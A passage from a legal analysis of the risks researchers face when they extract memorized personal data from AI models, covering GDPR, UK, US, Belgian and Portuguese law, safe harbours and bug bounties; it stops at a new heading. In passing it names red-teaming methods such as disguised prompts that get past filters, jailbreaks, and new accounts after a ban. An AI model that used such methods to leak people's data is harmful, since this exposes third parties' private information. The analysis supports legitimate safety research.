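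ICLE reasons similarly about the FTC's general power to act against unfair business practices, which must involve substantial injury to consumers. It argues that a model can't injure anyone until it produces an output. It also argues that California's privacy law doesn't cover parameters unless someone can reasonably link them to a person or an output discloses personal information. ICLE adds that an agency would probably face legal challenges if it treated parameters as regulated personal information without clear authority from Congress.

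ICLE is largely right about the five federal statutes. HIPAA doesn't apply to everyone who obtains a copy of a medical record, so a model trained on web data can memorize a diagnosis without making its developer subject to the law.

But the argument has little bearing on whether extraction is a breach, because extraction produces an output and ICLE accepts that outputs can create liability. State notification laws also apply to far more than hospitals and banks. California's covers any business that operates in the state and owns or licenses the relevant data. The brief doesn't discuss these laws, although they are the main source of breach duties for companies outside the regulated sectors.

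ICLE's account of California has a larger gap because it omits AB 1008, which the governor had signed 17 months earlier. ICLE is correct that the CCPA does not expressly list model weights, since lawmakers removed those words. But they replaced them with a test based on what an AI system can output, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that nothing counts until an output appears. ICLE's point about agencies and Congress doesn't resolve this, because California's legislature wrote the provision.

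The FTC argument also omits part of the legal test, under which a practice can be unfair if it is *likely* to cause substantial injury. The FTC therefore might not have to wait for someone to be harmed before acting against a public chatbot that readily gives out Social Security numbers. It would have a much weaker basis for action if the model merely contained a number that nobody could realistically extract.

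A defender of ICLE could cite Francis and colleagues, who read California's amendment as mainly about outputs. That reading would protect a developer whose filters reliably prevent disclosure, but not one whose filters have failed.

#### Who funds ICLE

ICLE's *About Us* says that it takes no government grants, does no contract research and receives support from affiliated institutions, "industry partners" and individuals, but names no donors. InfluenceWatch, citing tax filings, lists $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021 and, in 2022, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the association, a technology trade group, among the opponents of AB 1008.

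Google may also be a funder. According to InfluenceWatch, ICLE is the operating name of International Policy Network US. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which lists the groups that receive its most substantial US policy contributions, includes an "International Policy Network (IPN)". This is probably ICLE, since a London organisation of the same name closed in 2011, but the list doesn't name ICLE or give an amount. None of these records shows who paid for the brief. The funding is a reason to check what ICLE left out, but it doesn't make ICLE's reading of HIPAA wrong.

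### The four cases under US law

The table assumes that the people concerned live in California, the organisations operate there, and HIPAA covers both the hospital and the clinic. The column on lawsuits includes California's medical privacy law as well as the CCPA.

| Case | California breach notice | Right to sue in California | HIPAA notice | FTC health rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's email address | No | No | No | No |
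| Patient's record | Yes, if it includes the name | Yes, if the hospital was negligent | Yes, unless the risk is shown to be low | No |
| HIV clinic | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably, if the attack is reliable | No |
| Private phone number | No | No | No | No |

If the hospital's model outputs the patient's medical record number without their name, California's notification statute no longer applies, but HIPAA still may because it treats such numbers as identifiers.

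Under California's notification statute, the HIV clinic could deny that anyone acquired "computerized data" containing medical information, because the tester already had the person's name and received only a prediction. HIPAA avoids this question. California's definition of genetic data expressly includes inferences, but its definition of medical information doesn't. However, the latter covers "any information" about a person's medical history, which is broad enough to include the fact that they attended an HIV clinic.

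The result for the private phone number would change if the same passage contained the owner's name and Social Security number. Even then, the open-weight model's developer could argue that the tester took the data from a copy on a home computer, not from data the developer maintained. The tester could reply that the developer chose to distribute that copy and still holds an identical one.

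## The researcher's own legal exposure

A researcher who extracts a patient's record from a hospital's model holds a copy of that record, and data protection law applies to the copy whatever the researcher's motives. Criminal law and the provider's terms of service may also apply to how the researcher obtained it. In practice, people who test AI models have mostly risked losing their accounts. Regulators have fined researchers for mishandling personal data in other projects, but none appears to have fined anyone for extracting it from a model.

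### When a researcher becomes a controller

Reading, recording and storing extracted data all count as processing under the GDPR, so someone has to be the controller. When a company's staff do this work, the controller is normally the company. Nolte and colleagues point out that academics have more freedom to choose their own questions, data and methods, so the professor who leads a project may also be a controller. A security firm that tests a model for its developer is normally the developer's processor. An independent tester decides alone what to extract and keep, so the tester is the controller. The exemption for purely personal use does not cover a hobbyist who posts a stranger's details publicly online.

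A Belgian case shows how an individual can be held responsible. In 2018 EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, analysed tweets about a French political scandal. It used data on 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts by political leaning. After critics attacked the study before its release, the organisation and a university researcher who volunteered there both put raw data online to defend it, including users' political views and sexual orientation.

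Belgium's regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, held the volunteer and the organisation jointly responsible for the study in its *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), partly because the volunteer had chosen the software that collected the tweets. But it held that he was the only controller when he shared two of the files through a Dropbox link without his superiors' approval. It fined him €1,200 and the organisation €2,700. It had first proposed only a warning and a reprimand, but the French regulator objected and asked for a fine.

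The publication was unlawful although the tweets were already public, the volunteer meant no harm, and he soon took the files down. A tester who posts a list of names and numbers extracted from a web-trained chatbot would be in a similar position, even if every entry had once been on a public page.

Article 3 of the GDPR covers a controller based outside the EU only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. An American professor who extracts a Spanish plumber's phone number is probably not covered. Nolte and colleagues state the rule too broadly when they warn researchers outside the EU that the GDPR covers them if they process data from people in the EU.

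### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs a legal basis for processing. Consent is rarely practical, because a tester who runs an untargeted attack can't know whose data the attack will extract. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, discuss two alternatives.

One legal basis is a task in the public interest, which EU or national law must lay down. Laws on higher education may give a university such a task, and a private body can also rely on this basis if the law covers its work. A worthy aim is not enough without such a law. The Belgian regulator refused this basis to EU DisinfoLab because no law had authorised its processing.

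Most independent testers would have to rely on legitimate interests. This basis requires a genuine interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a fair balance with the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB says research can carry significant weight in that balance, whether or not it is commercial.

Necessity is the harder condition to meet. A researcher who wants to show that a model leaks phone numbers has to see some of them, but rarely needs to keep thousands or find out whose they are. The Belgian regulator held that EU DisinfoLab could have defended its study with pseudonymised files and restricted access. A tester could likewise count the matches automatically and keep only the totals and a few redacted examples. Testing with invented people or planted canaries would avoid this problem, but an outsider can't add them to a model that has already been trained.

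### Whether a leak test counts as scientific research

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for scientific research, such as using no more personal data than the project needs. Research with these safeguards benefits from looser rules elsewhere in the GDPR. For example, a researcher may store data for longer, and may refuse a request to erase data if doing so would seriously impair the research. National law can also limit people's rights to see and correct their data or to object to its use. The researcher still needs a legal basis for using the data, because Article 89 doesn't provide one.

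The draft guidelines presume that an activity is scientific research if it meets six factors:

- It follows a systematic method.
- It keeps to the ethical standards of its field.
- Others can check its results, and the researchers share them or will do so later.
- The researchers are independent, and they or their supervisors are qualified.
- It aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.
- It could contribute new knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

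A university team that extracts data under an ethics-approved plan and publishes a peer-reviewed paper should meet all six factors. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that works with a university to study bias in generative AI. A tester without a degree can qualify through proven experience. But someone who looks for leaks only to collect a developer's reward, and never publishes, may fail the third factor. They could still argue that their work is research, but they would have to justify that claim.

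The guidelines are not yet final, and Nolte and colleagues call the scope of Article 89 highly controversial. A tester would be unwise to rely on this exception alone to keep a large collection of personal data.

### Telling the people whose data came out

Article 14 applies when a controller obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned. The controller must tell that person who holds the data and why, normally within a month. The EDPB also applies it to new data that research generates, so Article 14 would cover a tester's conclusion that someone is probably a patient at the HIV clinic.

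Researchers are exempt from informing people individually if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's examples include very large numbers of people, contact details that are hard to find, and data more than ten years old. A team that has extracted thousands of fragments from a chatbot, many with only a name, has a good case for this exception, but someone who has extracted one professor's email address does not, because they can email the professor.

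Another exception applies if telling people would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A tester who wants to wait longer than the usual month so that the developer can fix the leak first would have a weak argument for using this exception. Early notice could attract attackers, but the delay would mainly protect the people whose data are still in the model, while the exception is meant to protect the research.

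The EDPB wants researchers to use these exceptions sparingly, and to publish a general notice, for example on a website, even when they don't have to contact people individually. Individual notices can also do harm. If a researcher writes to the home of a suspected HIV patient, someone else may open the letter.

### Health data

The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and the researcher needs an exception as well as a legal basis. According to the EDPB, the prohibition also covers inferred information, so the tester in the HIV clinic case needs an exception too.

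Explicit consent is one exception, but the tester would have to ask the patient before running the attack. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The EDPB expects researchers to check that the person actively chose to publish the information. A post by a friend or relative is not enough. Text from a model usually comes without its source, so a tester who extracts a sentence about a man's cancer may not be able to tell whether he wrote it, a relative did, or a hospital leaked it.

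That leaves EU or national laws on research. The EDPB lists examples from countries including Denmark, France and Germany. Each law sets its own conditions, so the same test may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. A tester whom no such law covers and who extracts the hospital patient's record should probably stop as soon as they recognise it, keep only what they need to report the leak, and delete the rest.

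### If the researcher's own copy leaks

A researcher who is a controller has the same duties after a breach as a hospital or a developer. If someone stole a laptop containing 4,000 names and phone numbers extracted from a chatbot, the researcher would probably have to notify the regulator. If a university is the controller, it must give the notice, so the researcher should report the theft to the university at once.

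The researcher's file may be more dangerous than the model because it lists numbers the researcher has already confirmed. An attacker would need many queries to extract those numbers from the model and would get wrong answers too. If the file leaked because of inadequate security and each person received the €100 that Germany's highest civil court suggested for loss of control, compensation would total €400,000.

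Encrypting the extracted data reduces this risk, and so does storing less of it. To prove later what they found, some researchers might store a hash of a phone number, which is a fixed-length code calculated from it. An ordinary hash gives little protection because there are only 10^10 possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. A hash that also depends on a long secret key is much safer if the researcher stores the key elsewhere.

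In the Belgian case, the regulator learned of the published files from complaints. Neither the organisation nor the volunteer had given any notice, and the regulator counted this as an aggravating factor.

### The UK offence of re-identification

Section 171 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it a crime to re-identify de-identified personal data, knowingly or recklessly, without the consent of the controller who de-identified them. Data are de-identified if processing has made it impossible to attribute them, "without more", to a specific person. The penalty is a fine with no upper limit. When the government introduced the bill, The Register's *UK Data Protection Bill lands* (2017) reported the concern that it made no specific exemption for security researchers. The final Act has a defence for them in section 172, which applies if all of these conditions hold:

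1. The person acted to test how well the de-identification worked.
2. They did not intend to cause or threaten damage or distress.
3. They reasonably believed that the re-identification was justified in the public interest.
4. They notified the UK's data protection regulator or the responsible controller without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the re-identification.

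The defendant has to prove these conditions. The researcher's 72-hour notification period under section 172 runs separately from the controller's. The notice can be private, so it doesn't prevent coordinated disclosure.

#### Whether it fits a language model

The offence applies most clearly if the hospital replaced patients' names with codes before fine-tuning its model. A tester who extracts a note and uses a rare illness and an admission date to work out whose it is has re-identified the patient. The defence also fits if the tester did this to find out whether the codes protect patients. A tester who extracts the note but does not try to identify anyone has probably committed no offence under section 171.

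The professor's email address and the private phone number are different because nobody de-identified them. A developer could argue that training de-identified both by turning them into parameters that nobody can attribute to a person "without more", and that a prompt re-identifies them. The Act's wording might just allow that reading. But it refers to a controller "responsible for de-identifying" the data, which describes a hospital that removes names better than a developer that trains a model to predict text. A court would probably be reluctant to extend a criminal offence that far. If it did, the defence might not cover a tester looking for memorized text, who isn't testing anyone's de-identification.

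The HIV clinic's case is uncertain. If the clinic removed names before training, the tester has linked a named person to the de-identified dataset, but not to a particular record in it.

#### Obtaining data without the controller's consent

Section 170 of the same Act fits extraction better. It criminalises knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the controller's consent, or keeping the data without consent afterwards. A tester who deliberately extracts a patient's record from the hospital's model could commit this offence without identifying anyone or bypassing any safeguard. The user who asks for a sample invoice and gets a real plumber's number would not commit it, as long as they had no idea the number was real.

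This offence has no defence for effectiveness testing. A researcher could instead prove the act was justified in the public interest, or that they reasonably believed the controller would have consented. A developer's published invitation to testers would help prove that belief was reasonable. Another defence covers people who act with a view to publishing academic or journalistic material and reasonably believe their act is justified in the public interest. A researcher who plans to write a paper can therefore use a defence that may be unavailable to someone who intends only to report the leak privately.

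### US anti-hacking law after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. His job entitled him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by misusing information they are allowed to obtain.

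Someone with a chatbot account is allowed to send prompts and receive answers. If an ordinary prompt returns a phone number, the user has not entered a restricted part of the provider's computer, so the CFAA is a weak basis for prosecuting simple extraction. The case is less clear when a tester disguises a prompt to get past a filter, because a prosecutor could argue that the filter restricts access. The Supreme Court also left open whether only technical barriers count as restrictions or whether a contract can count too.

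A blocked tester who returns under another name takes a greater risk. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Using a borrowed staff password to query the hospital's model would be riskier still.

In an older case, a server gave out personal data in response to simple requests. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a partner used a script to send guessed ID numbers to an AT&T website, which returned the email addresses of about 114,000 iPad owners. Auernheimer received a 41-month prison sentence under the CFAA. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 2014 because the trial had taken place in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether the requests were unauthorized access.

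The tester who extracts the private phone number has the strongest position under the CFAA because they run a downloaded model on their own computer. This doesn't help them under the GDPR, where their duties as a controller don't depend on whose computer they used.

#### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition, which requires the person to access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, to work in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use the results primarily to promote security or safety. A tester who extracts a few records, tells the developer and deletes them fits this definition well, but one who posts them online does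 not.

The policy was written with conventional security flaws in mind, and how much AI testing it covers is uncertain. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supports protection for AI researchers, points out that tests for bias or inaccuracy may not count as security research. The argument for covering extraction is stronger, because extraction can reveal confidential data to outsiders. That argument is strongest if extraction is a breach of security under the GDPR. If a developer argues that there was no breach because models normally regurgitate data, that also weakens the tester's claim to have found a security flaw.

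The policy guides only federal prosecutors. It doesn't stop a state from prosecuting a tester under its own law, or a company from suing under the CFAA if it can show a loss of at least $5,000 within a one-year period.

### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a researcher commits a crime by using a computer intending to access a program or data that they know they have no authority to access. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence doesn't require any damage, and the Act has no public interest defence.

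The UK courts also take a stricter view of authority than *Van Buren* does. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee who looked up customer accounts outside her assigned work, the House of Lords held that permission to access some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. A prosecutor could argue that a member of the public may ask the hospital's chatbot about visiting hours but has no authority to access patients' notes through it. The case would then depend on whether the tester knew they lacked permission. Someone who deliberately attacks the model to obtain notes would struggle to claim they thought they had it. Receiving a note by accident is not an offence.

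Security companies have campaigned for years to give researchers a legal defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and report vulnerabilities.

### Section 1201 of US copyright law

Section 1201 forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A film's encryption is the usual example. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption to test whether models are trustworthy.

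The Librarian refused, but mainly because the Copyright Office concluded that common methods of testing AI don't circumvent access controls, which helps researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three of these methods: using prompts that get past a model's guardrails, opening new accounts after a ban, and bypassing limits on the number of queries. Most extraction attacks on hosted chatbots use only these methods.

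This conclusion matters because section 1201 allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Ahmed and colleagues needed 5,179 disguised prompts for GPT-4.1. If each one were an act of circumvention, they could have owed about $1 million to $13 million.

The conclusion applies only to section 1201, and a court could disagree with it. Creating a new account after a ban may still be risky under the CFAA. A tester who breaks the encryption on a model stored inside a phone app has also circumvented an access control in the ordinary sense. An existing exemption for good-faith security research might cover that tester, but it has to be renewed in each rulemaking round, and the next decision is due in 2027.

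### Terms of service and the *New York Times*

A provider can act against a tester without relying on anti-hacking law, because every user accepts its terms. Longpre and colleagues explain that violating a company's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, also violates its terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or suing. They found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Open-weight models often come with terms too. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1, for example, restricts using the model to generate private information about people without a legal right to do so.

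A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. In 2022 an appeal court held that hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. An academic who sends a few thousand prompts would probably cause far less measurable loss than hiQ did.

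In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times*'s copyright case and alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. OpenAI said this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles, and had used deceptive prompts, which violated its terms of use, to exploit a bug. The newspaper's lawyer replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying.

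OpenAI made no claim under the CFAA in its filing, so the court did not need to decide whether the prompts were hacking in the legal sense. OpenAI used the word to suggest that ordinary users would never see such output. But the same description could hurt a developer in a data protection case, because extraction that exploits a bug and defeats the developer's safeguards looks much more like a breach of security. A developer that calls extraction a hack in a copyright case will find it harder to tell a privacy regulator that its model was working normally.

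The *Times* would also have struggled to rely on the Justice Department's policy. It was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, and the policy protects people who act solely to test or fix a security flaw.

### Which risks have materialized

Nobody keeps a full count of actions against people who test AI models. The known cases suggest this order, from most to least frequent:

| Risk | People testing AI models | Other researchers |
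|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Several reports | Reported on social media platforms |
| Data protection fine | None known for extraction | Belgian case, and fines against universities |
| Lawsuit or legal threat | OpenAI's allegation, with no hacking claim | Repeated threats and some lawsuits |
| Prosecution | None known for extraction | Rare |

Account suspension comes first because a company can impose it in seconds without going to court. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers have lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One of them, the film artist Reid Southen, lost accounts with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. A suspension also ends any other research that depends on the account. These reports come from the researchers affected, and companies rarely publish their side.

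The risk of a data protection fine is harder to rank. Nolte and colleagues cite at least 35 fines against universities, but the figure comes from a general database of GDPR fines and may include many unrelated to research. The Belgian case concerned publication, which suggests that a tester who keeps extracted data private and deletes it soon is at much lower risk.

Legal threats against researchers have a longer history in computer security than in AI. In 2001 the recording industry warned the Princeton professor Edward Felten that he could be sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which contains section 1201, if he presented his research on its music protection. He withdrew the paper but presented it later that year.

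Prosecution is the rarest risk, but good intentions don't always prevent it. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for unauthorised access. He had found a password in a company's software, used it to open a database and discovered that it exposed the data of about 700,000 shoppers.

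## Safe harbours and rules for reporting a leak

A safe harbour reduces a researcher's legal risk. It can be a developer's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith, or a law that protects researchers who meet stated conditions. Several AI companies have made such promises, and Belgium and Portugal have passed such laws. None of these safe harbours removes researchers' responsibility under data protection law for the personal data they extract.

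### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. In the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or section 1201, and waives any terms of use that would forbid their research. In the technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any account it suspends by mistake.

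The technical promise matters more in practice because account suspension is the most common known penalty. It is also harder to keep, since a stalker and a professor may send a chatbot identical prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys, so that the company can trace any misuse to the institution. A company that won't share the decision about whom to approve could instead run an open appeals process.

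They also object to policies that let the company alone judge whether someone acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's did in 2024. A company embarrassed by a researcher's findings has a reason to decide that the researcher broke the rules.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not intentionally access other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data anyway, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

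These privacy conditions suit someone who finds a customer's file by accident while looking for a bug in a website, but they fit extraction badly because the purpose of the attack is to obtain training data. Read literally, they would deny protection to anyone who set out to extract a phone number. They would also make the tester stop at the first real number, which is enough to report a leak but not to measure it. One hit in 50 outputs may come from a model that leaks in 2% of its outputs, or from one that leaks in 0.2% and happened to do so early. A better condition for extraction would limit how many records the tester may read and require software to mask the rest.

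Companies may worry that a safe harbour would also shelter criminals. Longpre and colleagues reply that researchers are protected only if they can justify their conduct afterwards, so someone who sells extracted personal data would not be. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because the company has to decide whether to let the prompts continue before it knows what the person will do with the results.

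### What companies have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

The broadest attempt since then is HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January 2026. HackerOne runs other organisations' bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. CyberScoop describes the safe harbour as an attempt to offer AI researchers protections similar to the Justice Department's charging policy. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from the company's terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim (HackerOne, 2026).

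HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guide for customers, says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively. This addresses one of the main complaints about earlier policies. However, the announcement doesn't include a promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

The protection also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a travel agency adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot built on another company's model, the model's developer has promised nothing. Adopting the safe harbour doesn't change which flaws a company accepts reports on, so it could display the badge and still exclude training-data extraction.

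The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, contains a narrower commitment that includes a technical safe harbour. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they have given access to. The evaluators must not intentionally access sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they obtain such data, they must collect only what is necessary, not spread it, and delete it as soon as they legally can. The term "user data" fits a customer's conversations better than a phone number the model memorized from the web. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The commitment doesn't protect a hobbyist with an ordinary account. Meta declined to sign the code.

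### Whether bug bounties cover personal data

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others.

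Very few of these companies say whether they want reports of leaked training data. Piao and colleagues counted four policies that accepted inference attacks and one that excluded them. Four policies accepted "data leakage" and two excluded it. Nine accepted "model extraction", which means stealing the model rather than its training data.

Meta has the clearest rules of the large developers. Its bug bounty covers reports that people can "leak or extract training data" from its language models. According to *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), Meta clarified its rules for language models in 2024 and had already received several useful reports about its generative AI tools.

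Google (2023) accepted reports of extraction only if the leaked information was sensitive and non-public. Under that rule, the patient's record would qualify for a reward but the professor's email address would not. The private phone number would depend on whether it was already public, which the tester might not know. Google announced a new AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports rewards of up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from Google's main products. The programme covers leaks of sensitive information "without user approval", which describes emails stolen from a user's inbox better than the phone number of someone who has never used Google's AI.

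The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in March doesn't list training-data extraction. OpenAI may still reward an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Blocking one phone number would count as a specific remedy, but removing every memorized number from a model would not. A leak may also fail the user-harm condition if the number's owner isn't a user. Some leaks might instead belong in OpenAI's separate programme for conventional security flaws.

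Microsoft rates the severity of membership inference attacks by the sensitivity of the training data, and counts an attack only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence. Both factors also help determine whether a tester has learned that someone was a patient at the HIV clinic.

#### Why a company might reject a valid report

Many programmes exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Piao and colleagues found jailbreaks mentioned 11 times and accepted only three times. Google said it excluded them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. The first reason doesn't apply if the jailbreak extracts a patient's record, because that harms someone outside the session. A tester who needs a jailbreak to obtain personal data should ask the company beforehand which of its rules would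 apply.

Five companies in the study excluded AI flaws that they couldn't reproduce. This is a problem for extraction, where the same prompt may give a different answer each time. A developer who tried the prompt from the Pythia example once would have an 84% chance of missing the leak. OpenAI's programme requires some attacks on AI agents to succeed at least half the time. If OpenAI applied that rule to extraction, it would reject a report of a prompt that leaked a medical record in one in six answers.

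A developer that pays for reports of extraction as a security or privacy flaw weakens any later argument that regurgitation is normal behaviour. A regulator could reasonably ask why the company's security team treated the leak as a flaw if its lawyers say it isn't one. The payment isn't a legal admission, though, since a company can also reward reports of design faults.

Bounty programmes also need to work within the deadlines for reporting a breach. Piao and colleagues found promised response times ranging from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible". Ninety days is far too long when a patient's record has leaked. Among the policies that didn't mention AI, only 9% named a specific law such as the GDPR.

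### What a company cannot promise

A company can give up its own right to sue, but not the powers of a regulator or prosecutor, or the rights of the person whose data came out of the model. Longpre and colleagues accept that their legal safe harbour covers only civil liability. Woolslayer (2025), in *A Safer Future for Security Research*, makes the same point about bounty programmes, although Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells them.

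Permission can still affect criminal liability, because the offences under the CFAA and the UK's section 170 require that a person acted without it. If a hospital publicly invites people to try to extract patient records from its model, a tester who accepts has a strong answer to both charges. A software firm that fine-tuned the model for the hospital can't give this permission unless the hospital has authorised it to do so.

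HackerOne also tells companies that authorising research may help distinguish it from a reportable breach under some privacy laws. This is partly right under the GDPR. A controller can authorise a tester to receive data, but a general invitation to look for flaws doesn't give the tester a legal basis for keeping a patient's record.

Permission given after an extraction offers much less protection than permission given beforehand. In 2016 two hackers copied data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign a confidentiality agreement. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025 and rejected the argument that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access. On that reasoning,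 a developer that learns of an extraction can't authorise it afterwards by sending the researcher a contract.

### Laws in Belgium and Portugal

Belgium has protected good-faith security research by law since 2023. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) reports that a new cybersecurity law clarified the conditions in October 2024. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority, explains them in *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB*. Anyone without malicious intent may look for flaws in systems located in Belgium, and normally doesn't need the owner's permission. Researchers who meet every condition have a defence to several crimes, including unauthorised access.

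People reporting a flaw must do no more than is necessary to show that it exists. They must send the organisation and the centre a short notice within 24 hours of discovering a potential flaw, and a full report within 72 hours of discovering it. They may not publish anything about the flaw without the centre's agreement. If the organisation has its own disclosure policy, they should contact the organisation directly and follow that policy.

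The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium describes the researcher as a controller under the GDPR. The researcher must process as little personal data as possible, store it securely, and delete it when the reporting procedure or any court case ends. If there is a "possible loss of personal data" that could put people at risk, the researcher must also tell the organisation and the data protection regulator within 72 hours. This duty clearly covers the theft of the researcher's laptop. It might also cover the leak the researcher discovered. That would go further than the GDPR, because Article 33 doesn't require researchers to report someone else's breach.

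Portugal followed with a decree of December 2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026). The law exempts researchers from punishment if they act only to find flaws, use proportionate methods, seek no improper financial gain and avoid unnecessary copying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* adds that they must not violate personal data protected by data protection law.

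On a strict reading, that last condition could exclude every successful extraction of a stranger's data. A more sensible reading would protect a tester who handled the data as the GDPR requires. In the case of the patient's record, a tester without an exception for health data would have infringed the GDPR and might therefore lose the criminal exemption as well.

| | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
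| First report | Within 24 hours | Immediately |
| Personal data | Strict minimum, handled under the GDPR | No violation of data protection law |
| Deletion | When the procedure or court case ends | Within 10 days of the fix |
| Publication | Only with the national centre's agreement | Findings stay confidential during the process |

Accounts of the Portuguese law differ on who must receive the report. Woolslayer lists the system's owner, the "data holder" and the national cybersecurity authority, while Infosecurity Magazine lists the owner and the data protection regulator. "Data holder" may mean the person the data describe, because the Portuguese version of the GDPR calls a data subject the *titular dos dados*. A tester in Portugal would be wise to report to both the cybersecurity authority and the data protection regulator, and to get legal advice about contacting the data subject.

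Both laws mainly cover access to computer systems. They could help someone who tests a model that a Belgian or Portuguese hospital runs on its own servers. They are less useful to someone who tests a chatbot hosted abroad, since the Belgian defence applies only under Belgian law. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has little need of them. Neither law removes the tester's duties under the GDPR. Portugal's ten-day deadline for deletion starts only once the leak is fixed, so it might never start if a number stays in downloaded copies of a model for ever. The GDPR would still require the tester to delete the number once it was no longer needed.

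### Whether regulators could fill the gap

Data protection regulators could publish a policy like the Justice Department's and say which extraction tests they will not penalise. They have some freedom to do this, because the EU Court held in September 2024 that regulators don't always have to impose a fine or another corrective measure when they find an infringement.

A regulator that adopted such a policy still couldn't stop someone from suing for compensation or create a new exception for health data, so legislators would have to provide part of the solution. The UK's legislators have already written a defence for people who test de-identification. A national policy might also fail in cross-border cases, where another country's regulator can object, as the French one did in the Belgian case about Twitter data. A joint policy from the EDPB would be more reliable.

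A useful rule would have to settle at least these points:

- how many real records a tester may read, and whether software may count others without storing them
- which legal basis applies, and which exception if the model reveals health data
- how soon the tester must report the leak and delete the data
- whether the tester or the organisation responsible for the model tells the people concerned

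The organisation is usually better placed than the researcher to tell the people whose data leaked. A hospital can find a patient's address in its own files, while a researcher might have to investigate the patient to find it.

One objection is that anyone could collect personal data and call it research. A low limit on the number of records would prevent mass collection, but it wouldn't stop a stalker who wants only one. The rule should also forbid testers from targeting a named person without that person's agreement. This would restrict research on the HIV clinic's model, because membership inference always targets particular records. Testers would need former patients to volunteer, or the clinic could add records of invented patients to its training data.

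### How researchers have handled leaks

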